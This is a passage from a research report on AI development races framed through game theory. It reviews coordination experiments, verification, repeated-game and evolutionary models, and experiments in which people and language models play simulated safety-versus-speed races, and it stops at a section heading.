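A player who is deciding between 7 and 1, and expects the others to choose one or the other, should choose 7 if the chance that all the others do so is at least 50%. Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, collected the results of several experiments with versions of this game. In the table, the second column applies the formula to the original payoffs, and the last two show what groups were doing by the fifth round:

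| Players | Confidence needed in each other player | Groups | Everyone chose 7 | Lowest choice was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 50% | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| **3** | 71% | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| **6** | 87% | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| **8 or 9** | 91–92% | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| **14 to 16** | 95% | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Doubt was enough to ruin cooperation in these groups, even though nobody could profit from exploiting the others, since choosing 1 paid $0.70 whatever the others did. The pairs' success is weaker evidence because the same two people played together repeatedly. Blume and Ortmann (2007) note in *The effects of costless pre-play communication* that much of the difference between pairs and larger groups seems to come from how experimenters match the players.

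Weber found that some large groups could sustain higher choices if they started small and grew gradually. All five groups that began with 12 players fell to 1, the lowest option. In nine other sessions, Weber started with two players and gradually added newcomers who had seen the group's record. Three of these groups were still at 7 when they reached 12 players, and two more were at 3 or above for at least two rounds at that size. In three sessions where newcomers had not seen the record, the lowest choice in each group was 1 by the time it had eight players.

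By analogy, two leading developers could begin an agreement and admit others once it had a visible record of success. But a developer outside the agreement can race while its rivals are still building trust, whereas people waiting to join the group in Weber's experiment could not harm it.

### Whether promises help

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that a promise of restraint may give a rival no information about a developer's plans. In a stag hunt where T is higher than P, a developer that plans to race still wants its rival to hold back, so a developer would promise restraint whatever it intended to do. If T is below P, as when governments punish only a lone racer, a developer that plans to race would prefer its rival to race too. It then has no reason to promise restraint falsely, so a promise of restraint is more credible.

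Charness (2000) tested Aumann's argument in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*. According to Weber, Charness found that communication helps small groups. Blume and Ortmann describe earlier experiments on a two-player game in which messages from one player helped somewhat, while messages from both reliably led to the better equilibrium.

Blume and Ortmann tested whether messages helped groups of nine coordinate, using the effort game and a more forgiving version in which earnings depended on the median choice. Before each of eight rounds, every player announced a number from 1 to 7, and everyone saw how many players had sent each number. Groups coordinated on the best outcome more readily when they could send messages, although the players did not all send the same one. This is encouraging for an industry with several leading developers, but Weber cites other experiments in which large groups had trouble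 coordinating even when they could communicate.

People also seem to take promises more seriously when lying has consequences for them. In *Coordination with Communication under Oath*, Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2015) asked players to sign a voluntary truth-telling oath before they exchanged messages. Coordination rose by nearly 50%, and players sent more truthful messages and trusted each other's messages more.

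Evidence of a rival's conduct is worth more than its promises when those promises are easy to make and self-serving. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, an experiment by Duffy and Feltovich, compared messages with information about what a player had done in the previous round. Messages worked better in games where players had reason to believe them, and observation worked better where they did not. A developer that suspects its rival would promise restraint in any case should ask to see what the rival is doing.

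### What inspection can and cannot change

Katzke and Futerman distinguish binding commitments, which change the payoffs, from verification, which changes only what each side believes about the other. They doubt that any realistic commitment could change the payoffs between states whose survival is at stake.

Suppose A is 60% sure that B is holding back, and the chance of catastrophe is 12%, so A needs to be 81% sure. An inspection would detect a secret project four times out of five and never raises a false alarm. If the inspectors find nothing, A's confidence rises to

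0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 88%

and A restrains. An inspection that caught only half of all secret projects would raise A's confidence to 75%, which isn't enough. At a 20% risk, A would have been confident enough without any inspection. Verification therefore matters most when the danger is only just high enough to make restraint self-enforcing, and in that range it also has to be fairly good.

Inspectors may learn more than whether a rival is complying. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), which Katzke and Futerman discuss, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance, but not so much that it endangers the inspected state. If it can't do both, states may prefer an arms race to an agreement.

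In the example, suppose that a developer that restrains must also admit inspectors, and that the secrets it gives away lower both R and S by 0.10. The confidence needed rises from 81% to 91%, so the inspection that made A 88% sure is no longer enough. If the loss is more than 0.20, R falls below T and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. At a 20% risk, the same loss of 0.10 raises the confidence needed only from 44% to 50%, so developers that see more danger can reveal more and still have reason to restrain.

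How much an inspection gives away depends on the technology. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that arms control is easiest when inspectors can tell military uses from civilian ones and the technology is not integrated throughout the economy and the armed forces. In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because it meets neither condition. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, for example with verifiable watermarks or separate hardware.

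Katzke and Futerman accept that controlling AI in general is unlikely to work, but they think superintelligence is different. A project to build it would need enormous data centres that other states could spot without inspectors, and no economy depends on superintelligence yet. They concede that this would change if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power. Their argument fits a separate government project better than a company that approaches superintelligence by improving the models it already sells. Such a company could use the same data centres for its existing products and for superintelligence, so a rival would need to know what was running inside them.

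## What changes when the choice is repeated

Developers release new models every few months, and each time they choose between restraint and racing. If one developer races now, its rivals may race in response later. That prospect can make restraint worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma with no one to enforce an agreement.

Take a prisoner's dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, and suppose that after each round there is a probability δ of another. Under a strategy called "grim trigger", a developer restrains until its rival races, and from then on it always races. Against such a rival, restraint brings 3 in every round, while racing brings 4 once and 2 in every later round. Restraint is at least as good if

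δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

which is one half here. If δ is 90%, a developer can expect a total of 30 from restraint and 22 from racing. If δ is 30%, it can expect 4.3 from restraint and 4.9 from racing.

Racing in every round is still an equilibrium, however. These are a developer's expected totals when δ is 90%:

| | Rival uses grim trigger | Rival always races |
|---|---|---|
| **Use grim trigger** | 30 | 19 |
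| **Always race** | 22 | 20 |

The repeated game is a stag hunt. Repetition removes the temptation to exploit a cooperative rival, but each developer still has to trust the other to show restraint at the start. A developer needs to be 11% sure of the other's restraint when δ is 90%, and 67% sure when δ is 60%.

At 90%, a threat to race for two rounds and then return to restraint is enough to deter a violation, so the punishment doesn't have to be permanent. This matters if a developer might wrongly accuse its rival.

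The argument that repetition encourages restraint fails if both sides know which round is the last. Neither can later punish the other for racing in that round, so both race. In the round before, each knows that its rival will race next time whatever happens, so both race then too, and so on back to the first round. People don't always follow this logic; Flood and Dresher's players, for example, sometimes cooperated in a hundred-round game. But a decisive victory causes a similar problem, because a developer that has won for good doesn't have to fear punishment in a later round.

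### Restraint as AGI gets closer

Abraham and colleagues extend their RAND model to a race of many rounds that ends when AGI arrives. In each round, AGI arrives with probability h. If it does, the two countries get the payoffs of the one-shot model. Otherwise, each earns an interim return from the AI it already has. This return is C if both restrain, M if both race, and F for a country that races alone.

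Suppose first that each country picks one pace and keeps to it until AGI arrives. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium if

h/(1 − h) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

The left side is the net gain from racing when AGI arrives, multiplied by the probability that AGI arrives in a given round. The right side is the interim income that a lone racer gives up in each earlier round.

In the earlier example with c = 10, racing alone improved a country's expected payoff on AGI's arrival from 60 to 74, a net gain of 14. Let C be 5 and F be 3, perhaps because customers abroad prefer carefully tested products. The expected totals for a country whose rival restrains are:

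| | h = 5% | h = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| **Average rounds before AGI arrives** | 19 | 2.3 |
| **Restraining** | 155 | 71.7 |
| **Racing alone** | 131 | 81 |

When h is 5%, the country restrains itself because it has many rounds of higher income to lose. It switches to racing once h passes 12.5%, so it races when h is 30%.

The approach of AGI doesn't always weaken restraint, though. If c is 40, a country that races alone is 16 worse off when AGI arrives. If racing also brings 2 more than restraint in each earlier round, the country races while h is below about 11% and restrains above that, because the shared harm is then close enough to outweigh the extra income. A warning sign may therefore strengthen or weaken restraint. News that AGI is near raises h, which weakens restraint if the last round is a prisoner's dilemma. News that haste is more dangerous than expected raises c, which always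 strengthens restraint.

### What the threat of punishment adds

In the version above, a country never reacts to its rival. Abraham and colleagues also consider grim trigger, under which one act of racing leads both countries to race until AGI arrives. Restraint then holds if

c + (1 − h)/h × (C − M) > h(0.5 − x)(A − B) + (1 − h)(F − M)

The left side is what a developer loses when permanent restraint becomes a permanent race. The right side is what it gains from a one-round head start, which is a better chance of winning if AGI arrives in that round and extra income if it doesn't.

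If c and C are again 10 and 5, but F is 7 and M is 3, racing alone also has the higher payoff in the short run. Restraint would then fail at every value of h without punishment, but with punishment it holds up to an h of about 43%. When h is 5%, the left side is 48 and the right side is 5. At 30% they are 14.7 and 10, and at 60% they are 11.3 and 16, so restraint fails.

Abraham and colleagues keep h fixed and leave a changing h to future work. Restraint could be harder to sustain with a rising h than with a fixed one. If both countries could foresee a round from which restraint would no longer hold, it would unravel from the start, as it does when players know which round is the last. Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive may therefore help to sustain an agreement.

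Repetition also can't create restraint that neither side wants. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh prove that if the risk is low and firms discount the future enough, two firms that start level with safety research race forever in every equilibrium, whatever threats they can make.

### Short races and long races

The theory so far assumes that developers calculate the consequences of their choices. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead models a population of 100 teams that race in pairs and tend to copy whichever strategy is doing better. A team can always take precautions, never take them, or be "conditionally safe", taking precautions at first and then copying its rival's previous move.

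In one of their examples, two teams share an income of 4 in each round in proportion to their speed. A safe team pays 1 for its precautions, while an unsafe team works 1.5 times as fast. If nobody checks for violations, a team's income per round is:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 4/2 − 1 = 1 | 4 × 1/2.5 − 1 = 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | 4 × 1.5/2.5 = 2.4 | 4/2 = 2 |

Each round by itself is a deadlock. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* uses the same four payoffs with human players, but the first team to finish the race also wins a large prize, which teams share if they tie. A team that was unsafe throughout also risks a disaster that wipes out all its gains, and a team that was unsafe half the time faces half the chance of one.

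Suppose the race takes 100 steps and the prize is 10,000. Two safe teams then average 51 per round each, including their shares of the prize. These are the averages for different chances of disaster:

| | 20% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 121.9 | 76.2 | 45.7 | 15.2 |
| **R** | 51 | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| **P** | 61.6 | 38.5 | 23.1 | 7.7 |
| **S** | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **Game** | deadlock | prisoner's dilemma | stag hunt | stag hunt |
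| **What most teams do** | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | safe |

Han and colleagues call the range below about 33% the "innovation zone", because teams do best on average if they all skip precautions. The range above about 78% is the "compliance zone", where teams learn to be safe without any rules. The "dilemma zone" lies between them, where all teams would do better if all were safe but most end up unsafe. It covers the whole prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunts in which racing is risk-dominant. With five teams instead of two, the dilemma zone extends up to 94%, because a single unsafe team can take the prize from all the others.

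Conditional safety doesn't help in this short race. A conditionally safe team loses one round to an unsafe rival before it responds, and it never catches up because both then move at the same speed. Copying the rival raises the team's average from 0.6 to about 2, but the rival still takes the whole prize. The model probably overstates the value of a small lead, since it leaves out the luck that could let a team one step behind win.

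In a race of a million steps, the prize adds almost nothing to the income from each round, and retaliation against unsafe teams works much better. Teams that are always safe displace unsafe ones only if the chance of disaster is above about 64%, but teams that are safe only when their rivals are do so above 25%.

### Where regulation helps and where it harms

In the short race, Han and colleagues recommend regulation only in the dilemma zone. They think it would be unnecessary at higher risks and would hold back useful innovation at lower ones. In the long race, they find a range where regulators should encourage risk-taking. With the numbers above, all teams would earn more by being unsafe whenever the chance of disaster is below 50%, but conditional safety can spread once that chance reaches 25%.

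This advice is unsuitable for catastrophes that harm the public. Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the teams' average payoff, and a team can lose no more than its own gains. That is why a 30% chance of disaster can count as acceptable. They also tested a version in which a disaster hurts the other teams, and the short-race results hardly changed. But a safe team that has already lost the prize has little left to lose, and the welfare measure still leaves out everyone outside the race.

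The type of penalty matters too. If inspectors catch half of all violations and the only penalty is a round's income, an unsafe team in the short race loses about 1.2 of its 152.4 per round, before allowing for disaster. It would accept that loss for a better chance at the prize. In the long race, an unsafe team facing a safe rival would lose half its income under the same inspections.

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) consider penalties that slow an unsafe team. A safe team can impose one by giving up some of its own speed, for example by spending effort on reporting misconduct. If safe teams are willing to stop completely to stop an unsafe rival, the dilemma zone disappears. Weaker penalties shrink it. However, when penalties slow the unsafe team a lot and the safe team only a little, they also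 suppress unsafe work in the innovation zone.

Rewards that speed up other safe teams avoid this problem but usually do less to reduce unsafe behaviour. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards when nobody knows how large the risk is, and penalties when it is clearly high. Another option is to punish only teams that break a safety promise. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models teams that choose between going their own way and signing a binding safety agreement. In the model, outcomes are socially beneficial throughout the short race when signatories who break the agreement are sanctioned.

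In all these models, any team can meet any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) found much less unsafe behaviour, and less need for regulation, in networks where a few teams have many more connections than the rest. It suggests that regulators could influence a whole industry through those few teams. This may apply to the many companies that build on a few leading models, but it is less reassuring about the developers of those models, who all compete directly with one another.

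### When risks build up

Slowing a rival down can also start a conflict. Root begins with the one-shot game between the United States and China that ends in mutual sabotage, then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes and the "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce. Each addition, including repeated play, makes competition worse.

That result is less surprising if gains from one round carry over into the next. In the simple repeated game, a betrayed country can always retaliate at full strength. If a betrayal leaves it permanently weaker, it can threaten less retaliation, which gives its rival more reason to betray it early.

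Root's last extension adds risks that accumulate, such as misuse, misalignment (AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend) and the spread of dangerous systems. These risks could create the conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. If each round of racing carries a 3% chance of catastrophe, the chance over ten rounds is 26%. With W = 1 and D = 9, Papenhausen's threshold is 10%, so a country would see a prisoner's dilemma if it considered only the next round and a stag hunt if it considered the whole race.

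This works because the country wins the prize once but runs the risk ten times. If every round brought its own prize, the benefits would build up along with the danger, and looking further ahead would make much less difference.

### Seeing a violation in time

Retaliation deters only if it comes soon enough. In the prisoner's dilemma at the start of this discussion, if there is a 90% chance of another round, restraint survives as long as the rival notices a violation after no more than six rounds. If the chance is 70%, the rival has to notice after one round.

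If firms could see and respond to each other's moves immediately, a firm that broke an agreement would gain no head start. Fudenberg and Koh show that in this case, unless the risk is very high, the threat of a permanent race sustains restraint exactly when both firms prefer lasting mutual restraint to lasting mutual racing. A prisoner's dilemma would therefore no longer prevent an agreement, though a deadlock still would.

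In their model, an agreement can survive longer reporting delays when the danger is greater. One example uses the earlier values of α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, with a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard whenever AI is ahead of safety research. Raising that hazard from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the longest tolerable delay about seven times as long, and at 1 or above, restraint can survive any delay. Rivals that see only a moderate danger therefore need faster reporting than rivals that see a greater one.

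A lasting relationship between rivals can harm everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh find cases in which two firms do better by taking turns at risky development than by both keeping pace with safety research. Each firm waits for its turn because it trusts the other to do the same later, so they use trust that could support restraint to take profitable risks.

Retaliation is also possible only if no single release settles the race. So far none has. The lead has changed hands repeatedly, and followers have caught up within months. A company that broke an agreement over its next model would probably still face strong rivals a year later. But a developer that expects its next model to automate AI research may treat that release as the last round, even though rivals caught up after earlier ones.

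More frequent checks help with both problems because they leave less time for a secret race to become decisive. In the RAND example with grim trigger, restraint fails if AGI has a 60% chance of arriving each year and countries can respond to each other only once a year. If they can respond every quarter, the chance that AGI arrives before the next response falls to about 20%. When the interim returns are also divided by four, a country loses 11.9 by starting a race and gains 5.7 from the head start, so restraint holds.

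## Experiments with people and AI models playing AI races

In theory, rivals who can see each other's moves can deter each other from unsafe development by threatening to retaliate. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave by pairing strangers online for a repeated race. Each player could see the other's last choice, earnings, accumulated risk and progress.

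Each participant ran a company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. A Safe choice moved the company forward by 1 step and an Unsafe choice by 1.5 steps. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so its expected length was nine rounds. The company that had gone further by the end won 100 points, and tied companies split the prize. Players also earned a small income each round, which was 2.4 for choosing Unsafe against a Safe rival (T), 2 if both chose Unsafe (P), 1 if both chose Safe (R) and 0.6 for choosing Safe against an Unsafe rival (S).

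Fernández Domingos and Han classify each round as a deadlock, so only a risk at the end of the race gave players a reason to choose Safe. The winner could suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Tied players each faced this risk, and losers faced none.

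These are the expected payoffs for the whole race if each player is either always Safe or always Unsafe:

| Maximum risk | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| **R** | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| **P** | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| **S** | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| **Game** | deadlock | stag hunt | stag hunt |

The race would be a prisoner's dilemma at maximum risks between about 13% and 51%. But players could also choose Unsafe just once. Against a rival who is always Safe, one Unsafe choice in nine rounds wins the race by half a step. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, that choice carries only a 10% risk, so its expected score is 99 points, compared with 59 for staying Safe. If both players choose Unsafe once, in the same round, each expects 54 points, and a player who stays Safe while the other does it gets 8.6. The stag hunt then becomes a prisoner's dilemma, as it did for small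 cuts in "Racing to the Precipice".

### What people did

Of 471 people who signed up through the recruitment site Prolific, 340 completed the experiment. From the second round on, they chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. At the 90% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe 56% of the time faced about an even chance of losing everything. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that people's willingness to take risks, measured in a separate gambling task, would affect how often they chose Unsafe, but the data supported neither prediction.

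Players responded more to each other. When a player was level with a rival and had just chosen Safe, the rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next by about 1.8. If the player had just chosen Unsafe too, the odds rose by a factor of 2.7.

The effect of being ahead or behind was less simple than the paper's title suggests. Its main regression implies these changes in the odds of an Unsafe choice for each extra step of lead:

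| Choices in the previous round | Change in odds |
|---|---|
| **Both Safe** | −26% |
| **Player Safe, rival Unsafe** | −8% |
| **Player Unsafe, rival Safe** | +19% |
| **Both Unsafe** | +23% |

After two Safe choices, players who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, while those ahead tended to stay Safe. But after choosing Unsafe themselves, leaders were, if anything, more likely than followers to choose it again. Fear of falling behind may therefore start an Unsafe streak, but it does not explain why leaders continue one.

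The result for two Safe choices is only just statistically significant. Fernández Domingos and Han found all these patterns after their original predictions had failed. The effect of the rival's last move is about half as large, and narrowly misses significance, in the regression they had planned, which gives each pair of players its own baseline. They also warn that the figures are associations and do not prove cause. Since every participant had a rival, the experiment cannot show how much more careful people would have been without one.

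The participants were members of the public, and the prize was worth £2, so their choices are weak evidence of how often a chief executive would cut safety. Their tendency to copy each other is more likely to carry over to chief executives, because people often do the same in other repeated games.

### AI models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game. Each model played 30 two-company races against a copy of itself. In the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people.

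The models also differed in how they responded to risk. These are the shares of Unsafe choices for five of them, with the human results from the second round on for comparison:

| Maximum risk | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5-nano** | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 84% | 71% | 63% |
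| **People** | 64% | 56% | 56% |

The evolutionary model behind the game predicts a much sharper change, with Unsafe play at 98% when the maximum risk is 60% and 2% when it is 90%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 also switched sharply, but at a lower risk. It almost always played Unsafe at 10% and almost never at 90%, and its overall Unsafe rate of 33% implies that it nearly always played Safe at 60% too. So it raced in the deadlock and held back in the two stag hunts. Playing against a copy probably made holding back easier, since two copies in the same situation tend to make the same choice.

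GPT-5.4-nano's average of 54% was close to the human average, but its choices followed a different pattern. The rival's last move was by far the best predictor of a person's next choice and among the weakest predictors of GPT-5.4-nano's. Pham and colleagues also grouped the players' first five rounds into eleven common patterns. Human players showed all eleven, whereas 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three and all of Claude Opus 5's into two. A developer or government that used one model to simulate its rivals would see far too narrow a range of behaviour.

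The models' caution also depended heavily on instructions. Describing the company's executive in the prompt as very willing to take risks, rather than very unwilling, raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured willingness to take risks made almost no difference to how often they chose Unsafe.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies, using two of the OpenAI models. Unsafe choices did not rise steadily with the number of competitors:

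| Companies | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5-nano** | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 84% | 87% | 84% |

This is weak evidence against the theory that more competitors mean more risk, because each combination of model, group size and risk level had only ten races, and the income from each round also changed with the number of companies.

In these larger races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading, 30% in the middle and 33% in last place, which is consistent with a fear of falling behind. But when the prompt described a risk-loving executive, the order reversed, to 63% when leading, 54% in the middle and 50% in last place. Pham and colleagues suspect this is because Unsafe choices are faster, so companies that often make them tend to end up in front. The same effect complicates the human data, in which winners had chosen Unsafe 16 percentage points more often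 than losers.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17%. They do not report this test for the seven models in the main comparison, some of which are much more capable. A model's choice of Safe could therefore reflect either reasoning about the risk or a bias toward the word itself.

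### Restraint in three different games

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared how models choose in different games. They used GPT-5.1 to turn entries in a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 short scenarios, including 490 prisoner's dilemmas, 317 stag hunts and 379 games of "chicken". In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival state makes the same choice.

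Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers head straight for each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Its payoff order is T > R > S > P. AI developers would be in this game if each wanted to race when its rival held back, but thought it so dangerous for both to race that it would rather hold back alone.

Fifteen models each made both players' choices without seeing the other player's. The table shows how often some of them reached the outcome with the highest total payoff, which in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt is mutual restraint:

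| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude 4.5 Opus** | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 59% | 31% | 91% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 18% | 85% | 91% |
| **DeepSeek V3.2** | 8% | 26% | 87% |
| **Grok 4.1 Fast** | 2% | 20% | 54% |
| **Average of all 15** | 47% | 57% | 77% |

On average, holding back was more common in the stag hunt than in the prisoner's dilemma, as one might expect from the payoffs. But Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2 held back more often in the prisoner's dilemma.

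These two models' choices may have reflected things that the payoffs in the scenario left out, such as the harm to the other side, in which case they were playing a different game from the one Cobben and colleagues intended. When given only the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemmas, without any story, the models defected 91% of the time on average. Adding explicit payoffs to the stories also made models less cooperative, lowering the share of best joint outcomes in prisoner's dilemmas and chicken by about 11 percentage points.

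Cobben and colleagues then tried several ways of improving the results with six of the models. A trusted mediator who privately advised both players worked best, raising the share of best outcomes across all games from 62% to 93%. Promises sometimes made the results worse. In chicken, both players raced 6% of the time without any help, 26% of the time when they could exchange messages, and 38% of the time when they could sign contracts. Models that learned that the other side would hold back often raced. Confidence that a rival will hold back is a reason to hold back in a stag hunt but a reason to race in chicken, so diplomats who mistook chicken for a stag hunt could do harm by offering reassurance.

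The models had nothing at stake, and each scenario was a single decision. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores do not describe the best systems of late 2026. The results are relevant to real races mainly when officials or executives ask AI for advice, and the differences between models are large enough to matter in those cases. In the autonomous-weapons scenario, for example, Claude 4.5 Opus chose to limit the weapons and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate.

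### Forty-three simulated races

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of "Intelligence Rising", a role-playing game that covers many years of AI development. The sessions took place between September 2020 and July 2024. Players usually formed four teams, representing the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. In each two-year turn, a team chose up to two policy actions and divided its AI research among projects, and it could keep these choices secret. The most advanced AI in the game would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deployed it, a dice roll helped decide whether it was safe.

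Gruetzemacher and colleagues give no exact count of races, but they write that companies "almost always" raced when all research was public, and that states competed directly in a large minority of games. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI in the last turn. Each team then rolled dice to determine whether its own system was safe, and one unsafe system was enough to give everyone a bad ending.

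In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from deploying. Most of the fighting was in cyberspace, but a few games ended with the use of nuclear weapons. Players attacked even leaders who had taken safety seriously, because they feared that the winner would permanently impose its values on them. This supports Katzke and Futerman's argument that racing can provoke a war even when the AI is under control. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that a good outcome often requires a prior agreement that lets both systems of government survive. In this report's notation, such an agreement raises L.

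Players agreed to slow down or develop the AI jointly in only a few games, and usually at least one important party broke the agreement. No team delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Some players did pause before anyone had built AI that advanced, and this often averted a catastrophe. This suggests that restraint is much easier to agree on before anyone is close to having the most advanced AI.

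The game's design pushed players towards racing. Its designers wanted companies to race ahead unless governments acted early, and they made AI progress faster than they expected it to be in reality. Teams had victory conditions, and the game ended soon after deployment. After a treaty, facilitators sometimes asked each party in secret whether it wanted to cheat, which may have given players the idea.

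The evidence also depends heavily on the three facilitators, who helped to design the game, judged the results of players' actions and wrote the paper with one colleague. They filled in written reports for only 17 of the 43 sessions. However, at least 39 sessions included people who worked on AI or its governance or were training to do so, and the companies' players often argued for safety. The sessions are therefore good evidence that people who understand the danger can still persuade themselves to race, but they cannot show how likely real leaders are to do so.

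### How to test a shared catastrophe

The simulation had a shared catastrophe but little experimental control. The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han was better controlled, but it put the risk only on winners, so losing protected a player from it. Suppose the maximum risk is 90% and one player always chooses Unsafe. A rival who starts with Safe and then copies the other player finishes half a step behind and keeps 16.6 points over nine rounds, while the winner can expect only 11.8.

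A better test would use the same race but let the winner's setback wipe out both players' earnings. The player half a step behind would then expect 1.7 points, less than the 6.8 it could get by choosing Unsafe throughout. Racing would become the best reply to a rival who races, as in Papenhausen's basic model. If participants chose Unsafe more often in this version than in the original, that would suggest that private-risk experiments understate the pressure to race.

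The designers would also have to deal with small cuts to safety. In the original game, a player gains by being Unsafe once even if the rival is certain to be Safe. If a single Unsafe choice instead brought the full 60% risk, cheating once would be worth 44 points, less than the 59 from mutual restraint, so restraint would be self-enforcing.

The experimenters should then tell some players, truthfully, that their rival must choose Safe in every round. Anyone who still chose Unsafe would be showing that they prefer T to R. If most players chose Safe with this guarantee but Unsafe without it, their problem would be a lack of trust. Another group should develop the technology without a rival, to show how much of the risk-taking comes from competition. In a final version, a setback could also cancel payments to people who aren't playing, because most of the people an AI catastrophe would harm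 have no part in the race.

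## Whether calling AI development a race makes it one

An AI developer has to judge for itself whether its rival will hold back. It relies partly on speeches, news reports and government plans, many of which describe AI development as a race. In an assurance game, such talk can be enough to start a race, because a developer that expects its rival to race does better by racing too.

Suppose A and B both put the risk of catastrophe at 15%, with W = 1, L = −1 and D = 9, so each needs to be 63% sure that the other will hold back. A is 70% sure of B. Then politicians in A's country start saying that B is racing. A thinks there is a 90% chance that they would say this if it were true and a 60% chance if it were false, since some of them have other reasons to say it. A's confidence falls to

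0.7 × 0.6/(0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 61%

and A races. The speeches were weak evidence, but A was already close to the threshold.

Talk of a race is often better evidence of the speaker's intentions than of its rival's. Suppose B was 80% confident that A would hold back, until A's government published a plan for winning the race. If B thinks a government that intends to race has a 90% chance of publishing such a plan, and one that intends to hold back has a 30% chance, its confidence falls to 57%. B then decides to race. A's officials may have been wrong to expect this when they wrote the plan, but publishing it led B to race.

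In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is better whatever the rival does, so nothing anyone says about the rival should change the choice of a player who cares only about the stated payoffs.

Race talk can still affect the payoffs themselves. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which officials and AI companies use the contest with China to argue against rules at home. In 2024, for example, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. A law that penalises reckless companies lowers T, so blocking it with talk of a race between countries can keep companies in a prisoner's dilemma with one another.

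### Warnings about race talk

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, considered the dangers of both the race narrative and an actual race, including developers cutting corners on safety and a greater risk of conflict. They thought the narrative had some basis, because research groups were competing for scarce talent and China had announced ambitious goals. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) argued that the "AI arms race" narrative rested on a mistaken view of the risks and created new ones.

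Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has since become more critical. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as writing that the story of a US–China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in significant respects remains one. He argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West. He thinks the real race to AGI is mainly among American companies, and that many people who talk about China stand to profit from doing so. He also warns that the story could become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

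Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, use Jervis's security dilemma to explain how this could happen. Each country's extra investment looks aggressive to the other, which invests more in response, and each round of spending seems to confirm that the race is real. They think the race metaphor "manufactures" this dilemma. That is plausible if each country would rather hold back as long as the other did, but two countries in a prisoner's dilemma would race even if nobody called it a race.

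### The Trojan horse race

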